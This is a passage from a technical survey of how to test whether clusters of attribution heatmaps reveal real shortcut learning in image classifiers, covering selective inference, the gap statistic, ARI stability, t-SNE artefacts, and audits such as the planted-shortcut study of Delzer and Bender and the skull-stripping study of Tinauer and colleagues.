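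All these selective tests need the variance of the data, or the full covariance matrix if the features are correlated. This is difficult to estimate because clustering distorts the result. In the median split, the standard deviation within the halves is 0.6 instead of 1, and using it would lower the selective p-value from 0.37 to about 0.06. The standard deviation of the whole sample would be correct here, but it would be too large if there were real groups.

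*Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) measured both errors for the k-means test. The test rejected 16% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level when the covariance was estimated within the clusters. It detected only 18% of real differences between groups when the covariance was estimated from the whole sample, compared with 78% when the true covariance was used.

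Their new test avoids estimating the covariance. It repeatedly rotates the data in the two clusters, which rearranges the points without changing their joint mean and covariance. It keeps only the arrangements for which the algorithm returns the same clusters. The p-value is essentially the share of these in which the clusters are at least as far apart as in the real data. In the same simulations, the test rejected 5.7% of true null hypotheses and detected 99% of the real differences.

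Chen and Gao also applied the selective test to patients' drug reviews, which a language model had converted into lists of numbers. k-means split 75 negative reviews of birth-control drugs into clusters of 41 and 34. An ordinary test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, while the selective test gave 0.14. For 300 reviews of drugs for depression, acne and birth control, the selective test found differences between all three pairs of clusters, with p-values of 0.005 or less.

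### Assumptions that attributions may break

The 2026 test works with any clustering algorithm that always returns the same result for the same data. It could therefore be used with SpRAy if the analyst fixed the random starting points. But it makes several assumptions that attributions are likely to break:

- **Normal distribution.** Many cells of a heatmap have almost no relevance, and a few have a lot. When Chen and Gao set 5% of their simulated values to zero, the test's error rate rose only slightly, to at most 7.4%. With heavy-tailed data it stayed valid after k-means but not after hierarchical clustering. Heatmaps can have far more zeros than 5%.
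- **Equal covariance.** LRP scores vary more for confident predictions. Converting each row to shares evens out the scale, but the shares add up to 1, which makes the covariance matrix impossible to invert unless the analyst drops a column.
- **Independent rows.** Frames from the same video game and scans of the same person are not independent.
- **Large clusters.** The two clusters together need at least two more members than there are features. For SpRAy's grid of 400 cells, that means 402 heatmaps. Chen and Gao reduced their own data to the 10 or 20 directions with the most variation, but this could remove a rare shortcut.
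- **No further selection.** The analyst must choose the pair of clusters in advance or test every pair. Browsing the clusters and testing the strangest one adds another choice that the p-value does not account for.

A rejection may therefore show only that the attributions are not normally distributed. Analysts can also check for cluster structure by simulation, which lets them choose a more realistic model of data without groups.

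### Comparing with structureless data

The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2001, compares a clustering with what the same algorithm achieves on data without groups. Let W_k be the total squared distance between the inputs and their cluster centres when there are k clusters. W_k falls as k rises even without any groups, so the method subtracts its logarithm from the average for random reference data:

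Gap(k) = average of ln W_k in the reference data − ln W_k in the real data

The simplest reference data are spread evenly over the range of each feature. The method chooses the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for simulation error.

Splitting the normal distribution at its median lowers W to 36% of its original value, while splitting evenly spread data lowers it to 25%. Gap(2) is therefore lower than Gap(1) by ln(0.36/0.25) ≈ 0.37, and the method correctly finds one cluster. If the numbers came from two groups centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the split would lower W to about 10%, and Gap(2) would be higher than Gap(1) by ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.92.

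The result depends on the reference data. Suppose two features are almost perfectly correlated, so that one normal population forms a thin diagonal cloud. Splitting the cloud in the middle lowers W to 36% of its original value, while splitting reference data that fill a whole square lowers it only to 62.5%. Because W falls further for the cloud, the method wrongly finds more than one cluster. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore also proposed a reference aligned with the main directions of the cloud. This version is usually the safer choice for attribution scores, because the scores of related features are often correlated.

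The same idea works for SpRAy's eigengaps. The analyst can simulate heatmaps from a single population with the same averages and covariance as the real ones, run the whole procedure on them, and see how large the gaps become by chance.

### Whether the clusters recur

To check whether clusters recur, the analyst needs a measure of agreement between two clusterings of the same inputs. The usual choice is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of inputs. Let N be the number of all pairs, A the number that share a cluster in the first clustering, B the number that share one in the second, and C the number that share one in both. Then

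ARI = (C − AB/N) / (½(A + B) − AB/N)

The term AB/N is the value of C expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one clustering divides ten photographs into two clusters of five, and a second is the same except that one photograph from each cluster has swapped places. There are 45 pairs, A and B are both 20, and C is 12. The clusterings treat 64% of the pairs the same way, but the ARI is only 0.28.

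Analysts can compare clusterings after several kinds of change:

- **Resampling.** They repeatedly cluster a random 80% of the inputs and compare the results for inputs that appear in both samples. This shows whether the clusters depend on a few inputs.
- **Retraining.** They train the model again from different random starting weights and explain the same inputs. A cluster that disappears may be specific to one trained model.
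- **Changing the attribution method.** Methods often disagree about individual predictions, so some disagreement between clusters is normal. Agreement is only moderate evidence, because different methods may all respond to where the object is in the picture.

Clusters can recur across samples even when the data contain no groups. If two analysts each draw 1,000 numbers from the same normal distribution with mean 0 and split them at the median, both cuts will be close to 0. The two cuts will disagree on only about 2% of new numbers, which gives an ARI of about 0.93. In a round cloud with two features, k-means could cut in any direction, so the agreement would be much lower. High stability may therefore mean only that a single population is stretched in one direction.

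The ARI can also stay high when a small cluster is lost. Suppose the first clustering of 300 photographs has clusters of 145, 145 and 10, and the second splits the ten evenly between the two large clusters. The ARI is still 0.93, although the small cluster, which might contain the shortcut, has disappeared. An auditor should therefore also match each cluster with the most similar one in the other clustering, and divide the number of inputs in both by the number in either. For the small cluster this is 5/155, or 0.03.

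### Gaps that come from the display

t-SNE and UMAP can make clusters look more distinct than they are. t-SNE, introduced by Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton in 2008, first converts distances into similarities. For a point i, the similarity of point j is proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The algorithm adjusts each point's width σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then places the points on the page so that their similarities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

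This hides differences in density. If the distances in one cluster are ten times as large as in another, σᵢ is also ten times as large, and the similarities are the same. A tight cluster of nearly identical heatmaps can therefore look like a loose collection of different ones. UMAP has the same problem because it also adjusts its scale around each point. In 2021, Ashwin Narayan, Bonnie Berger and Hyunghoon Cho developed versions of both algorithms that preserve density better.

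Distances between clusters in the plot are also unreliable. In t-SNE, two clusters have similarities of practically zero whether they are ten or a hundred widths apart, so the similarities barely constrain how far apart the clusters are drawn. In UMAP, each point's nearest neighbour gets the maximum similarity of 1, however far away it is. Sebastian Damrich and Fred Hamprecht showed in 2021 that UMAP's usual optimisation effectively reproduces only which points are neighbours, not the graded similarities it calculates first.

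t-SNE plots of pure noise can show gaps when the perplexity is low. Each point then has only a few effective neighbours, and small accidental clumps end up separated. In 2016, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson ran t-SNE on random points from one normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot showed what looked like obvious clusters. An analyst can guard against this by trying several settings, plotting structureless data the same way, and clustering the attributions themselves instead of their positions in the plot.

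### Whether the clusters mean what their labels say

Even real and stable clusters may not correspond to different ways of reaching a decision. Suppose a medical model adds 0.4 to the predicted risk of every smoker, whatever the patient's other features, and a quarter of the patients smoke. The SHAP value for smoking is 0.3 for smokers and −0.1 for everyone else. These values form two perfectly separated clusters that will recur in every sample. But the model uses the same formula for all patients, so the clusters only show who smokes, which is already a column in the original data.

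In heatmaps, the position and size of the object can have the same effect. Suppose a horse's relevance adds up to 1 and is spread evenly over 4 grid cells in a distant photograph and over 16 cells, including the same 4, in a close-up. The distance between these heatmaps is 0.43. If a fifth of the horse's relevance in the distant photograph shifted to a source tag in another cell, the new heatmap would be only 0.22 from the original. A clustering algorithm could therefore separate close-ups from distant shots more readily than photographs with the tag from those without it. Image format can also split one strategy into two clusters, as it did with the source tag in the horse photographs.

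As a control, the analyst can cluster the inputs without the attributions, using the same grid and settings, and calculate the ARI between the two clusterings. For photographs, the analyst can also run this check with outlines of the object, which record its position and size. High agreement suggests that the heatmap clusters may only reflect differences between the pictures. But it does not rule out a problem with the model, because photographs with a caption could form a cluster in both analyses even if the model relies on the caption.

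Low agreement suggests that the clusters depend on something besides the features in the control. This was the case for the horses, whose photographs formed a single cluster. Since the cause can still be as trivial as image format, analysts should also compare the clusters with simple properties, such as format, brightness, and the object's position and size.

Another control is to compute heatmaps for a different model on the same photographs. If these heatmaps show no clear clusters, as with the neural network and the horses, the photographs alone cannot explain the first model's clusters. A network with random weights also works as a control. It has not learned any strategies, so clusters that also appear in its heatmaps probably come from the images or the attribution method.

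If a cluster passes these checks, the auditor can test its label with an intervention, such as blanking out the same corner in every photograph and comparing how much the output changes in different clusters. Because the clustering used only the heatmaps, an ordinary permutation test is valid here if the auditor chose the comparison before seeing the changes.

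## Experiments in which the shortcut was planted

An intervention check tests one suspected feature in one model. To measure how well a clustering method finds shortcuts, researchers plant a shortcut so that they know the answer in advance. For example, they stamp a watermark on most pictures of one class, train a network on these pictures and cluster its attributions. Because they know which pictures have the watermark, they can count how many pictures ended up in the right cluster.

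Researchers who plant a watermark know which pictures contain it, but not whether the network uses it. If the network ignores the watermark, there is no reason to expect its attributions to separate the pictures that have one from those that don't. Researchers therefore also have to show that the network relies on the shortcut, usually by testing the network on pictures where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

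### Five datasets with known groups

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy can recover such groups when some of them are very small. They used five image datasets, each with two classes and one shortcut:

- Squares contains computer-generated images of a small square, which is either dark or bright. The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
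- CelebA Smiling contains photographs of celebrities who are smiling or not. Every photograph has a watermark in the corner, and the shortcut is how opaque it is.
- CelebA Blond uses the same collection to separate blond people from others. The shortcut is gender.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy tissue and of breast cancer metastases. The shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
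- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The shortcut is the follicle's size.

The researchers left Follicles as it was, so its shortcut is natural. For each of the other datasets, they built two versions of 1,000 images each, 500 per class. In the symmetric version of Squares, 490 dark squares have a bright background and 10 have a dark one, while the bright squares have the reverse. In the asymmetric version, only the bright squares are split 490 to 10, and the dark squares are split evenly. The other datasets follow the same pattern.

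They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, on each version. Most networks relied heavily on the shortcut. The one for symmetric Squares was 97.5% accurate on the validation images, which had the same imbalance as the training images. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of square and background, its accuracy fell to 51% overall and 1.8% in the worst combination. Gender was a weaker shortcut. The network for symmetric CelebA Blond averaged 73% over the four combinations and reached 38% in the worst. SpRAy may therefore have had difficulty with gender partly because the network did not always use it.

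Delzer and Bender then tuned SpRAy. They computed attributions at different layers of the network, varied the number of eigenvectors, and tried raw, averaged and shrunken attributions. They clustered the spectral embedding with four algorithms and also plotted it with t-SNE and UMAP. When the clustering algorithms failed, they drew the clusters by hand in ViRelAy, an interactive viewer for such plots.

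### How many labels were right

In the symmetric CelebA Smiling data, 10 of the 500 unsmiling faces have an opaque watermark and the rest have a transparent one. SpRAy put 30 faces in the opaque group, of which 6 (20%) belonged there. Of the remaining 470 labels, 99.1% were correct, and the errors were the 4 opaque watermarks it missed. In total, 472 of the 500 labels (94%) were correct. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because calling every watermark transparent would have been right 98% of the time without finding any opaque ones.

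The 30 faces could still give an auditor a clue, because 30 random faces would include only 0.6 with an opaque watermark on average. But four in five of the faces the auditor saw would lack the feature, so the auditor might easily give the cluster a different name.

The same calculation for every group of 10 with usable labels gives these results:

| Dataset and class | True size | Size according to SpRAy | Correct |
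|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 |

Another five groups of 10 images are missing because Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels. Three are in CelebA Blond, one is the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17, and one is in asymmetric CelebA Smiling. (They write that they left out the symmetric Smiling version, but their tables include it and omit the asymmetric one.) If these five groups are counted as failures, SpRAy found 58 of the 120 images in the rare groups.

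SpRAy can also make many errors when the groups are large and equal in size. The healthy tissue in asymmetric Camelyon17 has 250 images from each hospital, yet only 71% and 65% of the labels in SpRAy's two groups were correct, where random guessing would give 50%. Among the cancer images in the same dataset, SpRAy found 9 of the 10 rare ones. For Follicles, the share of correct labels ranged from 63% to 97% across the four groups.

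The results were best for background brightness, which is simple and fills most of the image. Delzer and Bender expected to do better on the watermark, since SpRAy had recovered the source tag in the horse photographs. But that tag was common and either present or absent, whereas every face here has a watermark, and the researchers divided the faces into groups at an opacity of 0.5. Faces with watermark opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 therefore look the same but belong to different groups. In an easier demonstration with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, SpRAy produced two clearly separate clusters.

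### Clusters that followed another feature

Some failed attempts produced clear clusters based on something other than the shortcut. In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture. These images stood out more than the rare images with the other hospital's colour cast, and SpRAy grouped them together. In CelebA Blond, the plots often arranged images by background colour instead of gender.

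These clusters may be real discoveries. All the images with a black bar showed healthy tissue, so the network could have learned to treat the bar as a sign of health. Background colour may also have been correlated with hair colour in the 1,000 photographs. The answer key covers only the shortcut the researchers had in mind, so SpRAy's score falls when it finds a second real shortcut. Delzer and Bender suspect this may also have happened with Follicles, although the clusters there looked roughly sorted by size, as intended.

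They did not test these possibilities. Pasting the black bar onto images of cancer would show whether it makes the network more likely to classify the tissue as healthy. Even if the bar has this effect, an auditor who looked no further than the bar would have missed the colour cast. The network classified only 55% of a balanced test set correctly, which a bar in a few images cannot explain.

### Clusters drawn by hand

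The automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels. For the bright squares in the symmetric version, clusters the researchers drew by hand matched the true groups almost perfectly, but k-means, hierarchical clustering and HDBSCAN did poorly on the same embedding. Only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, occasionally gave acceptable results.

Delzer and Bender suggest that the algorithms could not handle such unequal groups. The arithmetic of k-means supports this. If 490 points come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 more lie at a distance d from its centre, separating the 10 leaves a total squared distance to the cluster centres of about 490. Cutting the 490 in half instead leaves about 178 for them, plus about 9.6(d − 0.8)² for the 10 points, which join the nearer half. Separating the 10 is therefore better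 only if d is greater than about 6.5. A person looking at a plot would notice the small group at a much smaller d.

Drawing the boundary by hand also has problems, because the person has to decide which plot to trust. UMAP separated the true groups more sharply than t-SNE but also broke the majority group into several pieces. Someone who did not know how many strategies to expect could mistake each piece for a separate strategy. t-SNE tended to arrange the images by brightness in a continuous band, with no clear place to draw the boundary.

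The choice of layer mattered even more. For symmetric Squares, attributions from a middle layer gave two separate clusters, while those from the second-to-last layer scattered the majority group. For the other datasets, the best results usually came from one of the last layers before the output. The appearance of the heatmaps was a poor predictor of cluster quality. On CelebA, heatmaps that were easy to interpret often led to useless clusters, while on Squares, worse-looking heatmaps led to very good clusters.

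The researchers knew the shortcut when they made these choices, and could keep adjusting the settings until the plot separated the groups they were looking for. They doubt that someone unaware of the shortcut could reproduce their results. The accuracies in the table are therefore closer to the best SpRAy could do on these data than to what an auditor should expect. A fairer test would give the networks to people who don't know the shortcut and score the clusters they choose. It would also need to use interventions to check clusters that don't match the planted shortcut, or it would count real discoveries as mistakes.

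### What wrong labels cost

Group labels are also an input to methods that try to make a network stop using a shortcut. Delzer and Bender compared four of them, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO continues training the whole network, with more weight on the groups where it does badly.
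- P-ClArC estimates a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction, then penalises the network during further training for being sensitive to it.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent, with true labels first and SpRAy labels second:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
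|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

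SpRAy's labels gave a worse result than the true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons. On average, correction raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points with true labels and by 7.8 with SpRAy's, so the errors in SpRAy's labels removed about a quarter of the benefit. These figures exclude the datasets where SpRAy produced no usable labels. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels left the network worse than before correction.

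Individual differences in the table are unreliable. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy mislabelled only 3 of 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC scored 7 points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. The researchers trained many corrected versions of each network and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. Except in Follicles, each rare group had only two validation images, so a single image could change this average by 12.5 points.

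Wrong labels make this choice even less reliable. On CelebA Smiling, one of the 20 highest-scoring versions of RR-ClArC in validation with SpRAy labels would have done about as well on the test set as the best version with true labels. The researchers picked a much worse one because some validation images were mislabelled.

A fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters images until the network changes its decision, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If the true class has not changed, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. CFKD averaged 85% on these five datasets, although it brought no improvement on Camelyon17. The comparison slightly favors CFKD because the teacher was a network trained on balanced data. The teacher provides outside knowledge in place of the group labels, and in practice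 it would be a human expert.

### Known classes in place of a shortcut

The test of PCX on related animal classes also used groups known in advance, but nothing was planted. For each of seven animal families, Dreyer and colleagues drew eight random classes seven times, which gave 49 scores per network.

The result also depends on the attribution method. With a version of LRP that combines several propagation rules, PCX assigned only 42%, 57% and 50% of images correctly for the three networks, 10 to 21 percentage points below the earlier results with a simpler version. Changing the clustering method mattered much less. Assigning images to the nearest k-means centre instead of using the Gaussian mixture lowered the scores by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points.

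They also measured whether PCX could pick out images from five other classes of the same family. Its detection scores were 71, 79 and 83 for the three networks, where chance is 50. Maximum activity scored between 54 and 58.

This task was easier than SpRAy's. Dreyer and colleagues used the class labels to fit the prototypes, and each class had hundreds of images. SpRAy had to find unlabeled groups of 10 within a class. Good scores in the animal test therefore do not show that PCX would find a rare shortcut.

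### Shortcuts unknown to the user

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues used planted shortcuts to test explanations of individual predictions. Their networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class.

They verified that each network used its shortcut by adding the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it reclassified more than 85% of these images into the shortcut's class. A normal network had to reclassify fewer than 10% for each of the three shortcuts. This test provides a stricter ground truth than a record of which images contain the tag.

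They then compared heatmaps from four gradient-based attribution methods using a measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, the heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. With the blurred background, the figure was 0.13 to 0.21. An auditor can therefore use the heatmaps to confirm a suspected tag fairly well, but not a suspected blur.

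When an X-ray had a tag, normal networks also produced heatmaps whose similarity to the ideal one was 0.46 to 0.61, even though these networks did not rely on the tag. Tagged X-rays could therefore form a cluster even when the network ignores the tag. LRP was not among the four methods, so the size of this effect for SpRAy is unknown.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network on X-rays without the tag, to imitate an auditor who does not know about it. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They concluded that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. But by their own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the heatmaps from three methods did differ. Heatmaps from two normal networks trained from different random weights would also differ somewhat, so the comparison needs a baseline. An auditor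 also rarely has a normal network for comparison.

Clustering a whole dataset does not require a normal network, and the dataset can include images that contain the shortcut. But the shortcut can form a cluster only if the algorithm represents it suitably. Adebayo and colleagues examined this for ACE, which cuts images into segments and clusters them to find concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

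They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For networks that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw heatmaps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only among people who received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies. The warning also made people more suspicious of the normal network, whose median rating fell from 4 to 3 among those who saw no explanations.

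## Audits of trained models whose shortcuts were unknown

When nobody has planted a shortcut, the auditor has no known answer to compare the clusters with, and so has to label each cluster from examples and then confirm the label with an intervention check. A successful audit shows that a particular model uses a particular shortcut. It doesn't show how often clusters mislead, because researchers publish the clusters that revealed a shortcut and seldom mention the others, so ten published successes could come from 20 inspected clusters or from 2,000.

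### Artefacts in ImageNet

Anders and colleagues audited VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They computed LRP heatmaps, clustered them within each class and ranked the classes by separability score τ.

They had first tried the score on ten networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they coloured about 20% of the training images of one digit and tested it on digits that all had this colour. Five networks fell below 30% accuracy, and all five had a high τ. The score missed the shortcut in the network trained with coloured eights, which also tended to misclassify other coloured digits as eights but had a τ close to zero. The network trained with coloured ones was close to a false alarm, because it had a high τ although the colour affected its predictions comparatively little.

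To check the ranking on ImageNet, the researchers inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, classes with a suspicious feature tended to rank above those without one. In the other two sets, the researchers found suspicious features only sporadically, and τ predicted which classes had them no better than chance. Some of the bottom 20 had suspicious features too, so a low τ does not show that a class has none.

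This check is more informative than most published cases because it includes classes where the researchers found nothing suspicious. But they relied on their own understanding of each class to judge whether the pictures contained something suspicious, and they did not judge whether the network used it.

The class "laptop" had a very high τ. It contains a large cluster of nearly identical pictures of the same laptop lid, rendered from the same angle on a white background, each with a different pattern printed on the lid. Near copies like these would probably form a cluster in the images alone, whatever the network does with them. Other clusters contained mountain bikes in a grey frame with a watermark, garbage trucks with a watermark in the corner, and mannequins wearing stoles, with high relevance on the mannequin's head. From other image collections, Anders and colleagues list coloured plasters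 in photographs of skin lesions and shirt collars in portraits that a network classified by gender.

The researchers also measured which clusters were responsible for a high τ by leaving out one cluster at a time and recomputing the score. For "swimming trunks", they divided the heatmaps into 32 clusters. The two that contributed most contained similar-looking but valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not count as evidence for them. An auditor who inspected only the most separable cluster would have missed the third.

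The layer that best separated the artefacts also varied. The laptop lids and the grey frame, which look much the same in every affected picture, separated best in the input heatmaps, while the swimming-trunk clusters did so in attributions at an intermediate layer. Anders and colleagues suggest that more complex artefacts separate best at deeper layers.

### What changed when the artefacts lost their value

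To test some of these artefacts, the researchers cut each one out of an affected picture and pasted it onto pictures of other classes. They then trained the network further on the altered pictures, so that the artefact no longer pointed to one class. They call this augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC). For comparison, they gave another copy of the network the same further training with unaltered pictures. They tested both copies on 100 classes, once with ordinary validation pictures and once with the artefact in every picture:

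| Class | Artefact | Result with the artefact in every picture |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Lines between the pieces | The comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected one reached about 50% |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | The corrected network did clearly better |
| Stole | Mannequin head | The corrected network did slightly better |
| Garbage truck | Watermark in a corner | Little effect on either network |
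| Carton | Small Alibaba watermark in a corner | Little effect on either network |
| Stole | Rounded picture corners | Little effect on either network |

The garbage-truck watermark had a well-separated cluster and high relevance in the heatmaps, but pasting it onto every picture hardly lowered the network's accuracy. An auditor who relied on the cluster alone would have greatly overstated the fault.

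A natural shortcut can have a weak effect because it appears alongside genuine features of the class. Anders and colleagues illustrated this by adding a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set. In another version, they put the patch on 10% of all pictures and relabelled these as aeroplanes, so the patch was the only reason for the label. A method that looks for outliers in the network's internal activity detected the relabelled pictures perfectly but did barely better than chance on the real aeroplanes with a patch.

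The collapse for jigsaw puzzles also needs some caution, because puzzle lines cover much of the picture. The network may fail because it can't see the object, rather than because the lines suggest a puzzle. Further training with puzzle lines could also teach it to recognise partly hidden objects. Counting how many of the altered pictures the network classified as jigsaw puzzles would separate these explanations.

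Correction did not visibly lower accuracy on the ordinary validation pictures. That is good for users but is weak evidence about the shortcut. If the artefact is as common in the validation pictures as in the training pictures, removing a useful shortcut should slightly lower the measured accuracy, even if the network becomes more reliable elsewhere.

Cutting and pasting does not work well for a mannequin's head, which looks different in every picture. For such artefacts, the researchers represented the shortcut as a direction v in the network's internal activity, using a linear classifier that separates affected pictures from clean ones. P-ClArC, which Delzer and Bender later tested, removes this direction by replacing the activity x of each picture with

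x − v·vᵀ(x − z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average activity of the clean pictures. Every picture then has the same coordinate along v as an average clean picture, and the network needs no further training.

At one layer, adding the mannequin direction to pictures from all 100 classes lowered the average output for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 (on a scale where the largest output for each picture is 1). It raised the output for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought the two outputs back to 0.87 and 0.11. This is largely by design, since the method removes the same direction that the test adds. As Anders and colleagues acknowledge, the recovery doesn't show that the direction represents mannequin heads. They therefore also checked heatmaps, which showed less relevance on the heads after correction at a deep layer.

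Those heatmaps showed that the cluster the researchers had called "rounded corners" could equally well have been named after a blue stole. Every affected picture shows the same person wearing that stole, so no set of examples can separate it from the corners. Correction at an intermediate layer reduced the relevance of the corners, but correction at a deeper layer mainly reduced the relevance of the stole and even increased that of the corners.

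### Brain scans with and without the skull

Preprocessing can create a shortcut that is not in the original data. Many brain-scan studies use skull-stripping, in which software removes everything outside the brain, leaving a sharp artificial edge around the tissue. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks use this edge to recognise the disease.

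The researchers took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls of similar age and sex from ADNI, a large research database. They kept all scans of one person in the same part of the data, so no network was tested on people whose scans it had trained on. They prepared the scans in eight ways, with or without the skull and either with the full range of brightness or in black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. At the lowest threshold, a scan without the skull keeps most of the tissue inside the brain's outline. Higher thresholds also bring out the ventricles and the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease.

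For each version, they trained a small three-dimensional network up to 30 times, with different data splits and starting weights. They also tested the networks on Austrian scans that they had not used in training. The table gives the average area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Brightness | With skull, ADNI | With skull, Austria | Skull-stripped, ADNI | Skull-stripped, Austria |
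|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Black and white, low threshold | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Varying the preprocessing tests two parts of the suspicion. If the networks needed the contrast between grey and white matter, removing it should lower their performance, but in the skull-stripped ADNI scans performance fell by at most 0.04. If the edge around the brain helps, removing the skull should improve performance, and it did at every brightness setting. The gain was largest at the low threshold, where the scan contains little besides its outline.

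The researchers compared networks with McNemar's test, which counts only the scans that exactly one of two networks classified correctly. The skull-stripped black-and-white networks differed significantly from the full-brightness one in fewer than 10% of comparisons. This doesn't prove that the networks are equally good, because with only about 300 scans in each test set, the test would usually miss a real difference of three or four percentage points.

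A larger gap in the comparison is that a network trained on outlines has to use them. Its results show that outlines contain enough information to classify the scans, but not that a network trained on full scans uses them too. For that, Tinauer and colleagues relied on heatmaps. In the network trained on full-brightness, skull-stripped scans, relevance was concentrated at the edge of the tissue. Its heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those of the skull-stripped black-and-white networks, but only 0.08 to 0.23 with those of networks trained on scans that included the skull. A more direct test would be to keep the trained network fixed and alter the outline in its test scans.

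Clustering contributed less. The researchers applied SpRAy to the scans and heatmaps of all eight versions. Only one set of heatmaps, from the high-threshold scans that included the skull, formed clusters that matched the diagnosis, one for controls and two for patients. Both patient clusters had relevance in similar brain regions, and one also had it on the skull, which the researchers describe as an unexpected strategy. They suggest that the lack of such clusters in the other versions is a sign of biases from preprocessing.

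That reading is weak because a network with fairly accurate predictions produces different outputs for patients and controls, so clusters that match the diagnosis may only separate high outputs from low ones. The absence of clusters also has many possible explanations, including a single strategy that works for everyone. The evidence for a shortcut comes mainly from the differences between preprocessing versions and from the Austrian scans.

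On those scans, the skull-stripped, full-brightness network lost about nine percentage points of accuracy, while the corresponding network with the skull lost none. Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes in the Austrian data relative to ADNI, which would mislead a network that relies on volume. This shift can't explain every drop in accuracy, because the middle-threshold network with the skull also fell to near chance on scans whose volumes had not shifted. The Austrian patients and controls also came from two separate studies, which may differ in other ways.

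Whether the outline counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so volume is a valid sign of it, unlike a photographer's tag on a horse picture. But a measurement that changes with the data source is unreliable, and a doctor may want the network to add something to a simple volume measurement. In Austria, skull-stripping barely helped the network, which scored 0.73 with it and 0.72 without it.

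### Attribution graphs

Researchers often want to know how a language model reached its output as well as which words influenced it. An attribution graph shows which internal features influenced one output. Its nodes are the input tokens (words or word fragments), internal features, and the possible next tokens. Each link has a weight that estimates how much one node contributed to another. A smaller graph that keeps only the important nodes is called a circuit.

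Researchers have often studied how language models answer the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In several models, they found that features associated with Dallas activate features associated with Texas, which then raise the output for "Austin". These models therefore seem to work out the state as an intermediate step.

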